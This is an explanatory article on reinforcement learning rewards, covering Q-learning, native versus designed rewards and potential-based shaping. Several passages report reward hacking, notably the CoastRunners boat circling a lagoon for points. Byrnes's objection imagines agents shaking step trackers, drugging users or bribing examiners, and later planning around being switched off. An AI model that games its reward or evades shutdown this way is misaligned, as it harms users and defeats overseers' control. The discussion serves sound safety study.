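# Native and shaped rewards in reinforcement learning, and why agents are trained in simulation

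## How an agent learns from reward by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by acting and then receiving a number, the reward, that scores the result. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. Supervised learning, the method behind most image classifiers, starts from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A reinforcement learning agent gets only a score, often long after the decision that earned it, and has to work out which of its choices led to that score. Programs have learned backgammon and Go this way, and engineers use the same methods to control robots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the subject as "sequential decision-making under uncertainty". Each action brings a reward and also changes the situation in which the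 agent must choose next.

Delivery robots are already at work, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) includes a picture of one made by the company Starship. This section uses a much simpler, imaginary robot as its example. It has to carry a parcel from a gate to a door across a yard of six squares, one of which is an open stairwell.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Stairwell | Door |
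| A | B | C |

The robot moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west, and cannot leave the yard. A trip ends when it reaches the door or falls down the stairwell, and then somebody carries it back to the gate. For now, we take the rewards as given: 10 for reaching the door, −10 for falling, and 0 for every other move.

### Once round the loop

At each step the agent receives the state, which is the information it has about its situation. Here the state is only the square the agent stands on. The agent picks an action, the environment returns a reward and the next state, and the loop repeats. For example, the agent might start in state Gate, move south, receive a reward of 0, and end up in state A.

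Researchers usually describe the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), a starting state, and the discount factor explained below. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. When the paving in the yard is dry, every probability is 0 or 1.

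The environment includes everything the learning program cannot change at will, even the robot's own wheels, motors, battery and sensors. It also includes whatever computes the reward, even if that runs on a chip inside the robot. If the agent could set its own reward, it would have no task to learn.

The single loop is also a simplification. Gammelli and colleagues describe a quadrotor drone in which a planner produces new trajectories about 10 times a second, while a flight controller beneath it runs at around 200 times a second. One "move east" in the yard would involve many such planning and control steps.

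An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. For example, a policy might be to go south from the gate, east from A, east from B, and north from C. A policy can also assign probabilities to actions, such as by tossing a coin at the gate. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward.

More of what, exactly? An agent that chased only the next reward would see no reason to leave the gate southwards, because that move pays 0. Its objective is instead the return, the total of rewards over time, with later rewards usually counted for less:

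G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first move, r₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The calculations below use γ = 0.9 for two short paths from the gate.

- South, east, east, north. The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 10, so G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 7.29.
- East. The robot falls at once and the trip is over, so G = −10.

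Discounting keeps the sums finite when a task never ends, and it also makes the return depend on when rewards arrive. Suppose the robot goes south, returns to the gate, and then takes the good route. The parcel arrives two moves later and the return drops to 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.90. The quicker trip is worth more, even though no reward in the yard depends on speed. Discounting also shrinks later penalties. A robot that goes south, east and then north into the stairwell has a return of −8.1, while one that falls in immediately has a return of −10. If γ were 0, the parcel would add nothing to the return from the gate.

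### What a square is worth

The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows a particular policy. Under the safe policy above, C is worth 10, B is worth 9, A is worth 8.1 and the gate is worth 7.29. Each value equals the reward for the next move plus 0.9 times the value of the square it leads to. When each move has only one possible result, this relation is v(s) = r + γv(s′), the simplest case of the Bellman equation, which most learning algorithms use in some form.

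Reward and value can easily differ. The move south from the gate earns nothing, but it leads to a square worth 8.1. Value also depends on what the agent will do later. If the robot tosses a coin at the gate to choose between south and east, and behaves sensibly afterwards, the gate is worth half of 7.29 plus half of −10, or about −1.36, even though the rewards haven't changed.

Chance in the environment affects values in the same way. Suppose rain makes the paving beside the stairwell slippery, so that one in ten eastward moves from B ends in a fall. The value of B drops from 9 to 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7.1. On any one trip the robot either crosses safely or falls, so only an average over many trips comes close to 7.1.

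Anyone who knows T and R can compute all of these values without moving a robot. The agent has to learn because it does not know T and R.

### Why the robot has to try the move

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) starts with an agent that does not know which actions will yield the most reward. To find out, the agent must explore, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know.

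One widely taught learning rule, Q-learning, makes the point concrete. The robot keeps an estimate for every pair of square and move, and after each move it corrects that estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate at the next square − old estimate)

The step size α controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9, the paving is dry, and every estimate starts at 0. On the first trip, the estimates for going east and south from the gate are both 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. It happens to pick east and falls, which lowers the estimate for east to −5. On the second trip it prefers south, where the estimate is still 0. Suppose it then happens to go along A, B and C to the door, and repeats that route on the next three trips.

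| Estimates after | Gate, east | Gate, south | A, east | B, east | C, north |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 (fall) | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trip 2 (delivery) | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Trip 3 (delivery) | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| Trip 4 (delivery) | −5 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Trip 5 (delivery) | −5 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| True value | −10 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Only falling changed the robot's estimate for "Gate, east". Before trip 1, its estimates did not distinguish the stairwell from ordinary paving. After five trips, its estimate for going north from B is still 0, even though that move also leads to a fall, because the robot has never tried it.

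What the robot learns from a positive reward spreads back only one square per delivery, so it doesn't reach the gate until the fourth. This is the difficulty with sparse rewards, which are zero at most steps. *Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* (2015) explains that when only the goal gives a reward, the agent has no indication of how to behave anywhere else, and learning converges more slowly. The problem is small in a yard of six squares. In a yard of ten thousand, a robot moving at random might run its battery flat many times before it first reached the door, and until then it would have no positive reward to learn from. Dense rewards, which carry information at most steps, would give it some guidance before then.

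Several methods can reduce the number of trials the robot needs. Better algorithms carry credit back over many moves at once. An engineer can start the robot with sensible guesses instead of zeros, or give it a map. A neural network can apply what the robot learned about one stairwell to another that looks like it. All of these methods use knowledge from a person or from earlier trials. Without such knowledge, the robot has to try a move to learn what it is worth.

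The robot must also decide when to stop trying new actions. After trip 5 it has a route that works, and following that route is exploitation, which means choosing the action with the highest current estimate. If the owner now fits a steel grating over the stairwell, the direct route takes two moves and has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, better than the current route's 7.29. But a robot that only exploits will always go round by A, B and C, because its estimate for east is −5 and it never tries east again to correct that estimate.

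A robot that keeps exploring will find the grating if there is one, but will keep falling if there isn't. A common compromise is for the agent to take its best-rated action most of the time and a random one with some small probability ε. With ε = 0.1 and a random choice among the moves open to it in each square, a robot that has already learned the yard perfectly still ends up in the stairwell on about 9 trips in 100, some of them from the gate and some from B. Lowering ε over time reduces the falls but also makes the robot less likely to notice that the yard has changed. No value of ε removes this tension, which researchers call the exploration–exploitation dilemma.

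All of this has assumed that somebody can carry the robot back up the stairs undamaged, which is a generous assumption about stairwells.

### Native, designed and shaping rewards

We have not yet said where the rewards of 10, −10 and 0 come from. In practice, rewards have different origins, and we need separate names for three cases.

A native reward comes from what happens in the world where the agent has to act. Examples for the robot are the repair bill after a fall and the customer's payment when the parcel arrives. A designed task reward is one that engineers write to state the goal itself, such as the table of 10, −10 and 0 above. A shaping reward is an extra reward that engineers add to guide learning towards the goal, such as one point for every move that brings the robot closer to the door.

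The shaped reward is then the sum R′ = R + F, where R is the native or designed task reward and F is the shaping reward. A bonus for getting closer to the door would help because the value of reaching it spreads back slowly to earlier positions. It would also give the robot a point for stepping from the gate into the stairwell, which lies in a straight line between the gate and the door. The −10 penalty outweighs that point here, but a shaping reward could work against the goal in other cases, and a theorem establishes which kinds of shaping reward avoid this problem.

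"Native reward" is not a standard term. Papers write "environment", "true", "task" or "extrinsic" reward, and these terms do not all mean the same thing. *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015) describes a designer adding a shaping reward to the "true reward signal", then calls the original rewards "environmental". *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) contrasts a "true underlying extrinsic reward function" with a "designed reward function". The survey *Core Challenges in Embodied Vision-Language Planning* (2021), which covers agents that combine sight, language and movement, describes work in which "extrinsic" covers both the reward for success and a dense reward for progress towards the goal, although the progress reward is shaping by the definitions above.

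The usual terms are inconsistent, and they also fail to distinguish rewards that depend on real consequences from rewards that a person wrote. In most of these papers, the "true" reward is R, the reward before F was added, but a person may well have written R too. The repair bill and a line of code that returns −10 at the stairwell's coordinates would both count as the "true" or "environment" reward, although only the bill depends on what a fall actually costs. The word "native" marks that difference. People could dispute how sharp the difference is, since even a repair bill has to pass through a sensor or an accounts department before it becomes a number.

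The meaning of "shaping" also varies. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) distinguishes reward engineering, which is writing the reward function, from reward shaping, which modifies that function to speed up learning without changing the optimal policy (the policy with the highest expected return). *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) defines shaping more loosely, as adding extra reward to an environment, usually to make training faster. The looser definition is more useful here because it includes rewards that an engineer adds to help the agent but that accidentally change the optimal policy.

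A delivery robot's work in a real yard already has consequences that could serve as rewards, such as a customer paying for a parcel. Yet according to Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, the reward signal most often comes from a human who explicitly programs a function from the agent's observations and actions to rewards. He regards this as a serious obstacle, because reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if someone has to define such a function for each of many new environments before an agent can start work there. Engineers also tend to train the robot in a simulator, a program that imitates the yard but has no real parcels or paying customers. Why do engineers write their own rewards and train the robot in a simulator if the real world already provides rewards?

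## What makes a reward native

The parcel robot's repair bill, which is native, can change when the yard changes, even if the line of code that returns −10 at the stairwell does not. Suppose the owner fits the steel grating over the stairwell. The robot can now roll across without falling, so the repair bills stop. The code still returns −10 because the coordinates are the same.

We can call a reward native if it comes from an event or quantity in the world where the agent will work, so that the reward changes when the event or quantity changes. A reward is designed if it comes from a rule that the agent's trainers wrote to stand in for that event or quantity.

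Some rewards are mixtures. For example, the trainers could fit a tilt sensor and subtract 10 points whenever it registers a fall. They chose the penalty, but the robot has to fall before it loses any points, so we count this reward as native. The size of the penalty can still change what the robot should do. In the rain, B was worth 7.1 with a penalty of 10. With a penalty of 1,000, B is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −91.9, and the robot does better to go back and forth between the gate and A forever.

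### Origin, role and frequency

People often hear "native" as "sparse" and "engineered" as "shaped". The confusion goes away if we ask three separate questions about any reward.

- **Origin:** does something in the agent's working world produce the number, or does a rule that the trainers wrote?
- **Role:** does the number state the goal, or does it only guide the agent towards the goal?
- **Frequency:** does the number carry information at most steps, or only at a few?

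"Native" is an answer about origin and leaves the other two open. "Shaping" is an answer about role. The parcel robot could receive any of these:

| Reward | Origin | Role | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's payment for a parcel | World | States the goal | Sparse |
| The cost of the electricity for each move | World | States part of the goal | Dense |
| The strength of the radio signal from the customer's doorbell | World | Guides | Dense |
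| 10 at the door's coordinates, 0 elsewhere | Trainers | States the goal | Sparse |
| −1 for every second before the robot reaches the door | Trainers | States the goal, with speed included | Dense |
| 1 point for every move that brings the robot closer to the door | Trainers | Guides | Dense |

Rewarding the robot for the strength of the doorbell's radio signal would be shaping, because no owner wants a strong signal for its own sake. This is true even though the signal is a measured quantity that gets stronger as the robot approaches, without anyone having written a rule to make it do so.

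Well-known systems are just as mixed. Mathewson describes the reward that DeepMind used to train its Go program as 0 for every move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Engineers wrote that reward, and it is sparse and contains no shaping. They also had to define a win, because Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases. They trained the program under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which give every game a computable score. In Cart Pole, a classic exercise in which a simulated cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, the agent earns more the longer the pole stays up. People wrote that reward too, and although it arrives throughout the task, it still measures the goal itself.

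OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2 had a shaped reward, a weighted sum of signals from the game. Dota experts chose the weights at the start. OpenAI also trained a version that received only a reward for winning and a penalty for losing. This reward was also engineered, but it wasn't shaped. According to Mathewson, the version that used it learned about ten times more slowly.

### Who chose the signal and gave it its sign

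Whether a higher measurement is better depends on what someone wants. A shopkeeper wants a low reading on the electricity meter, while the owner of a solar farm wants a high one. So for any native reward, we can ask who chose the quantity and who decided that more of it is better.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as its reward. Players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course, though most people would say the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught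 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The game's makers chose the targets and gave them positive points, and OpenAI then used the game's score as the agent's reward. The score is a native reward if the agent's job is to play CoastRunners, since events in the game produce it and OpenAI wrote no rule of its own. If the job were to race real boats, the same score would be a stand-in. Either way, the problem was using the score as the goal, because OpenAI wanted the agent to finish the race and the score rewarded something else. The result was reward hacking, which means collecting high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and it happened with a reward that the agent's trainers had found ready-made.

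The score can be native even though programmers wrote it. A shop's profit also depends on things people wrote, such as price lists and tax codes, but it is native to the business because it changes with actual sales and costs. The owner still chooses profit as the quantity to maximize, and the owner's landlord might prefer a different one. The period matters too, because the shop can raise this month's profit by not servicing its delivery van, even though that may reduce profit later.

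A wearable's step count is harder to classify. The user chooses it as a reward, positive if she wants to get fit and perhaps negative if she is resting a broken ankle. But the device measures movement, and its manufacturer wrote the rule that converts movement into steps. Strictly, the native quantity is the device's movement, and how well that measures walking depends on who or what is moving the device.

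Exams come closest to designed rewards. Examiners write the questions for a Spanish exam and set the pass mark so that a pass will indicate that the student knows Spanish. If a tutoring program receives a reward for each pass, its own trainers didn't decide what counts as a pass, and the result depends on what the student writes. So the reward is native if the program's job is to get students through the exam. If its job is to teach Spanish, a pass is only evidence that it has done so, because the student could have memorised last year's paper.

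No trainer chose pain as a signal. An animal's body produces it, and the animal cannot pick a different one. Natural selection made pain negative, presumably because animals that enjoyed injury left fewer descendants. In the other four cases, a person chose the signal and its sign, so a native reward can involve as much human choice as a designed one. But once trainers have chosen a native reward, they don't control the value it takes.

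### Rewards that evolve

Pain also raises the question of whether it defines the animal's goal or guides the animal towards something else. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues distinguish an agent's fitness, which in nature is reproductive success, from the reward it learns from. They then search for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness.

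Their first experiment used a simulated grid of 6 × 6 squares with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box always contained food. After opening a box, the agent had to eat on the next step, before the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate. The agent learned by Q-learning, the rule from the parcel yard. Singh and colleagues tested it with 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled layouts. Each function assigned a number to each combination of hunger and the state of the boxes.

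The best reward function rewarded more than eating, although eating alone is the obvious thing to reward. In a lifetime of 10,000 steps, it gave the agent 0.7 for having just eaten while both boxes were open, and 0.3 while only one was. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half open, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. Agents with the best reward based on eating alone mostly stayed beside one box, waiting for it to close.

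In a second version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still gave a higher reward for opening a box (−0.01) than for staying hungry beside closed ones (−0.05). The agents spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

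Psychologists call a reward intrinsic if it makes an activity worth doing for its own sake, like curiosity, and extrinsic if it comes from a particular outcome, like food. Singh and colleagues conclude that no hard and fast computational feature separates the two. Eating helps fitness directly and opening a box helps it indirectly, with many degrees between. The experiment is small, searching over only a handful of features, and it can't tell us how any real animal's rewards arose. It does show that a built-in reward can still act as a guide. Pain is a given for the animal, but in relation to fitness it looks a lot like a shaping reward.

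### Does the environment send the reward?

In the standard textbook account, the environment sends the agent its reward. Sutton and Barto, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, accept that animals and robots presumably compute rewards inside their own bodies, but they count those rewards as external because the agent cannot change them at will. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, make the reward part of what the agent perceives. In their account, the environment implicitly defines the goal because it determines when rewards arrive.

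One objection is that the −10 is not found anywhere in the yard. The yard contains paving, a door and a flight of stairs. It can supply the robot with camera images and the number of times its wheels have turned, but something else has to evaluate what happened and turn it into a number. *Framework for Learning and Control in the Classical and Quantum Domains* (2023) places the reward's origin outside both the agent and the environment, and finds that it seems to require a third party. In engineering, that third party is the designer.

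Singh and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between a reward, such as a piece of food, and a reward signal, which neurons in the brain produce. What reinforcement learning researchers call a reward is a reward signal in this sense. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the environment into an external part, the world beyond the animal's skin, and an internal part, the rest of the body and brain, which produces every reward signal. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, draws the same distinction but then uses "reward" to mean the reward signal, as nearly everyone does.

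Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the line between agent and environment on a diagram. Singh and colleagues say that their version does not materially change the framework. As Sutton and Barto use the word "environment", the environment sends the reward by definition, whether the reward comes from the repair bill or the line of code. This definition specifies where the number enters the agent but leaves its origin open, so it does not imply that the world supplies rewards.

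Mathewson thinks the mistake has practical consequences. Researchers could program rewards because they had programmed the environments, he writes, but "we do not program the world." He says rewards have come from human judgement in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of, and invites readers to correct him. If he means that people choose the signal and its sign, the cases of the boat and the exam support him. But people don't always set the signal's value, since the owner who chooses repair costs as a reward doesn't control what the garage will charge.

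He also sees a trade-off between making the reward part of the environment and making it part of the agent. A reward that belongs to the environment lets researchers compare several agents against one standard. If each agent has its own reward, researchers lose that comparison but don't have to write a reward for every new environment.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, treat the boundary between agent and environment as an open question, but they don't claim that the agent computes its own reward. They also discuss the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number. They report a proof by Michael Bowling and co-workers that a reward that depends only on the current situation can express a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires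 that for any two outcomes the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them, so no two outcomes can be incomparable.

Native rewards run into this quickly because they come in different units. The parcel robot's owner measures repairs in pounds and deliveries in minutes, and may also have to account for a passer-by's broken wrist. To train the robot on all three, somebody has to decide how much each counts relative to the others. An owner who refuses to do so has preferences that no single reward can express. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, a write-up of a journal-club session, Hadi records that a participant asked Abel where rewards come from. Abel answered that the hypothesis takes preferences as given and that their source is a separate question.

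### The case for grounded rewards

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 preprint of a book chapter by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues for learning from the world's own signals. Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They criticize how developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Typically, an expert judges whether the model's answer is good before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and argue that an agent trained this way can never discover a strategy better than the rater can appreciate.

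They want "grounded" rewards instead, which are signals that arise from the environment itself. A health assistant could learn from the user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a science agent that aims to reduce global warming could learn from measured carbon dioxide levels. They expect such signals to be plentiful, and their examples include profit, exam results, energy consumption and hunger.

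"Grounded" and "native" mostly overlap, but they differ in some cases. Silver and Sutton accept a material's tensile strength as a grounded signal even when the figure comes from a simulator. By the definition above, that figure is designed, because the simulator's rules stand in for a real piece of metal. Silver and Sutton also accept reports from people who have experienced the results, such as a cook who has eaten the cake and says it was tasty, as opposed to an expert who only approved the recipe. User ratings cause other problems when a company trains on millions of them.

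Silver and Sutton see that an agent which pursues one fixed signal would be hard to direct, so they sketch a reward function that the user can adjust. A neural network takes in the agent's dealings with the user and with the world, and puts out a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might return some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps

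The user also occasionally reports how satisfied she is, and the system changes the weights in response. If she says after a week that she is exhausted, w₃ might go down and w₂ up. Learning therefore happens at two levels, with the agent acting to increase the weighted sum and the system adjusting the weights to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton hope that a small amount of human feedback could direct a large amount of learning from the world this way.

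The scheme has the same structure as the experiment with the boxes, in which the experimenters searched for the reward that led the agent to eat most. Here, the user's satisfaction takes the place of food, and heart rate and steps become guides towards it. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton likewise describe user feedback as the overall objective and the combination of signals as an intrinsic reward that serves it. People still determine which measurements from the world count and whether each is rewarded or penalised. But they would judge the outcome occasionally instead of judging every answer, which would significantly reduce their work if the proposal succeeded.

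### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make reinforcement learning agents safe, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their reward scheme would be dangerous. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he considers how a very capable agent could raise the number in each of their examples. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug her to lengthen her sleep, or bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam.

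These are all failures of role, like the boat in the lagoon. The signals are still native, because the tracker does register movement and the exam result is real. But a native origin guarantees only that something in the world changed the number, and that may not be the thing the user wanted.

Silver had anticipated some of this in a podcast that Byrnes quotes. He said that a system with the overall goal of supporting people's well-being would notice their distress and change course before it did much damage. He added that he did not claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes replies that distress signals are measurements too, and that an agent could raise its score by forcing or altering people so that they show fewer of them.

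The two-level scheme may not help. Byrnes considers a system that adjusts the weights on a hundred different signals. If every possible setting of those weights rewards dangerous behaviour in a capable agent, it makes no difference how well the system chooses between them.

That argument depends on its "if" clause being true. Byrnes supports the clause with examples and a challenge to readers to write a reward function he can't break, but these don't prove it. Whether it is true also depends on what the agent can do. A fitness assistant that can only send messages can't take a user's tracker, though it could suggest that she shake it. A user who notices the suggestion can complain, and the adjustment that Silver and Sutton describe might well fix the problem.

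Byrnes largely accepts this about present systems. Engineers train an agent, watch it, switch it off when it misbehaves and change the reward. He expects this routine to keep working for a good while, then fail once agents can foresee being switched off and plan around it. A reader suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems, which would reduce the danger. Byrnes answered that the usual routine would probably fix the cheating seen in language models of the time, but that he was worried about later systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much bigger part.

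He considers one way out that follows from the definition of return. The user could ask for better fitness over the next hour only. An agent with such a short horizon has little reason to seize control of anything, but it also can't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want from it.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered there. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the programme. The company trains agents purely from an environment, with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company.

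Another objection to Byrnes uses a human example. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of his post describes a captured revolutionary who dies under torture rather than reveal a secret. Talking would have stopped the pain, so in a sense he refused to hack his own reward. The commenter argues that if human learning can produce such a person, some combination of learning methods must be able to produce such an agent. Byrnes agrees. He thinks most people have innate social drives that make kindness and following norms rewarding in themselves, and he suspects that a reward function with a similar effect exists for machines. He has been trying to work out how the human reward function operates, and says nobody knows yet.

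## When shaping keeps the goal and when it changes it

The delay that a sparse reward causes can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an agent might have to pass 20 junctions in a corridor, turning left or right at each, with a reward only at the far end. Any wrong turn puts it back at the start. An agent that turns at random needs 20 correct turns in a row, which takes about 2.1 million turns on average.

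The idea of shaping rewards comes from animal training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, gives the example of a dog learning to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then only for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. A trainer who sees the dog sitting in the closet waiting for biscuits can stop handing them out, but engineers usually write a shaping reward once and leave it on, so the agent can keep collecting it.

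### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a distant goal. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that carries credit back over many moves at once. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

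When the bicycle circles far from the goal, it gets closer for about half of each lap and further away for the other half. On a circle with a radius of 50 metres, it gets up to 100 metres closer and then moves back the same distance. The agent was rewarded for getting closer and not penalised for moving away, so it could collect the reward for the same 100 metres on every lap.

In Parr's version of the story, the agent gets a bonus for balancing, and it circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves attribute the circling to the reward for direction. Both bonuses are flawed because the agent can collect them repeatedly without finishing the task.

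In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to four states in a row with a goal after the fourth. Each step between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Walking straight from the first state to the goal gives a total of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

With a bonus of 3 for each forward step between the four states, a forward step earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step still earns −1, so one step forward and one back nets +1. The direct walk earns 106. Going forward and back once before setting off raises the total to 107, and doing so twice raises it to 108. Because each repetition adds 1, there is no best moment to leave for the goal, and an agent that never leaves can collect unlimited reward.

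Discounting can hide this defect. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever has a discounted return of about 51 and walking directly to the goal has one of about 103, so the agent still heads for the goal. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so the agent goes back and forth instead.

### Charging for the way back

The solution is to take the bonus back when the agent steps backward. If the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the change in potential is added to the reward for each step, a forward step still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a backward step now earns −1 − 3 = −4. One step forward and one back nets −2, as it did before shaping. Klassen gives the goal a potential of 9 too, so the direct walk still earns 106. Every finished walk from the first state now gains exactly 9 from shaping, however many detours it takes, so detours are no longer worth making.

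Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a theorem. Choose any potential function Φ, a number for each state, and add this shaping reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The shaped reward R + F then has the same optimal policies as R alone, even if Φ is inaccurate or makes no sense.

The proof adds up the shaping rewards along a trip. Take three moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂ to s₃, and discount each shaping reward in the same way as any other reward in the return:

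- First move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Second move: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Third move: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, leaving γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a trip of N moves, the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the trip ends in a state whose potential is 0, the first of these terms is 0. If the trip never ends, that term shrinks towards 0 as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). This holds for every path, so it also holds for the average over paths when chance plays a part. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's value from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best and the gaps between policies don't change.

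The yard with the parcel robot gives a check with discounting. Let the potential be minus the number of moves to the door, ignoring the stairwell. The gate gets −2, A gets −3, B gets −2 and C gets −1. The door and the stairwell get 0 because trips end there. With γ = 0.9, the safe route earns these shaping rewards:

| Move | Shaping reward | After discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Gate to A | 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7 | −0.7 |
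| A to B | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2 | 1.08 |
| B to C | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 = 1.1 | 0.891 |
| C to door | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.729 |
| Total | | 2 |

The total is 2, which is −Φ(gate). Going straight into the stairwell also earns 0 + 2 = 2. The safe route rises from 7.29 to 9.29 and the fall from −10 to −8, so the gap between them stays at 17.29.

### What "necessary" means here

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which people often overstate. They write in their abstract that any transformation other than potential-based shaping or a positive linear change to the reward, such as doubling all of it, "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the task. As Parr puts it, for any shaping reward that isn't potential-based, there is some Markov decision process in which it changes the optimal policy.

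So a bonus of the wrong form can be harmless in a particular task. The forward bonus of 3 did no harm with γ = 0.99 and a goal worth 100. But if the goal were worth only 10, the direct walk would be worth about 16, while going back and forth would still be worth about 51. An engineer who knows the task's transitions and rewards well enough can check that a particular bonus is harmless. Engineers usually can't check this, and the potential form is meant for those cases.

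### The potential as a first guess

Ng and colleagues pointed out that the optimal value function V*, which gives the return from each state under the best policy, would be an especially good potential. Shaping lowers every value by Φ(s), so with Φ = V* the best achievable value becomes 0 in every state.

In the yard, V* is 7.29 at the gate, 8.1 at A, 9 at B and 10 at C. With these values as potentials, moving south from the gate earns 0 + 0.9 × 8.1 − 7.29 = 0, and each correct move after that also earns 0. Moving east from the gate earns −10 − 7.29 = −17.29, and going back from A to the gate earns 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1, about −1.54. The robot now gets an immediate penalty for each mistake, equal to what the mistake loses it in the long run, so it no longer needs to look ahead.

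Anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, but engineers can approximate it. As Klassen recounts, Ng and colleagues used a grid in which each move gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. An agent heading for the goal makes roughly 0.8 squares of progress per move, so they set the potential to minus the grid distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential.

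In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is about how many moves the whole task takes and n is how many of its five stages the agent has completed. With t = 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 at each flag.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for Q-learning, shaping with a potential Φ is exactly equivalent to adding Φ to the initial value estimates. The paper compares two learners. One starts with some table of estimates and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with the same table, but with Φ(s) added to the estimate for every action in state s, and receives no shaping reward. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

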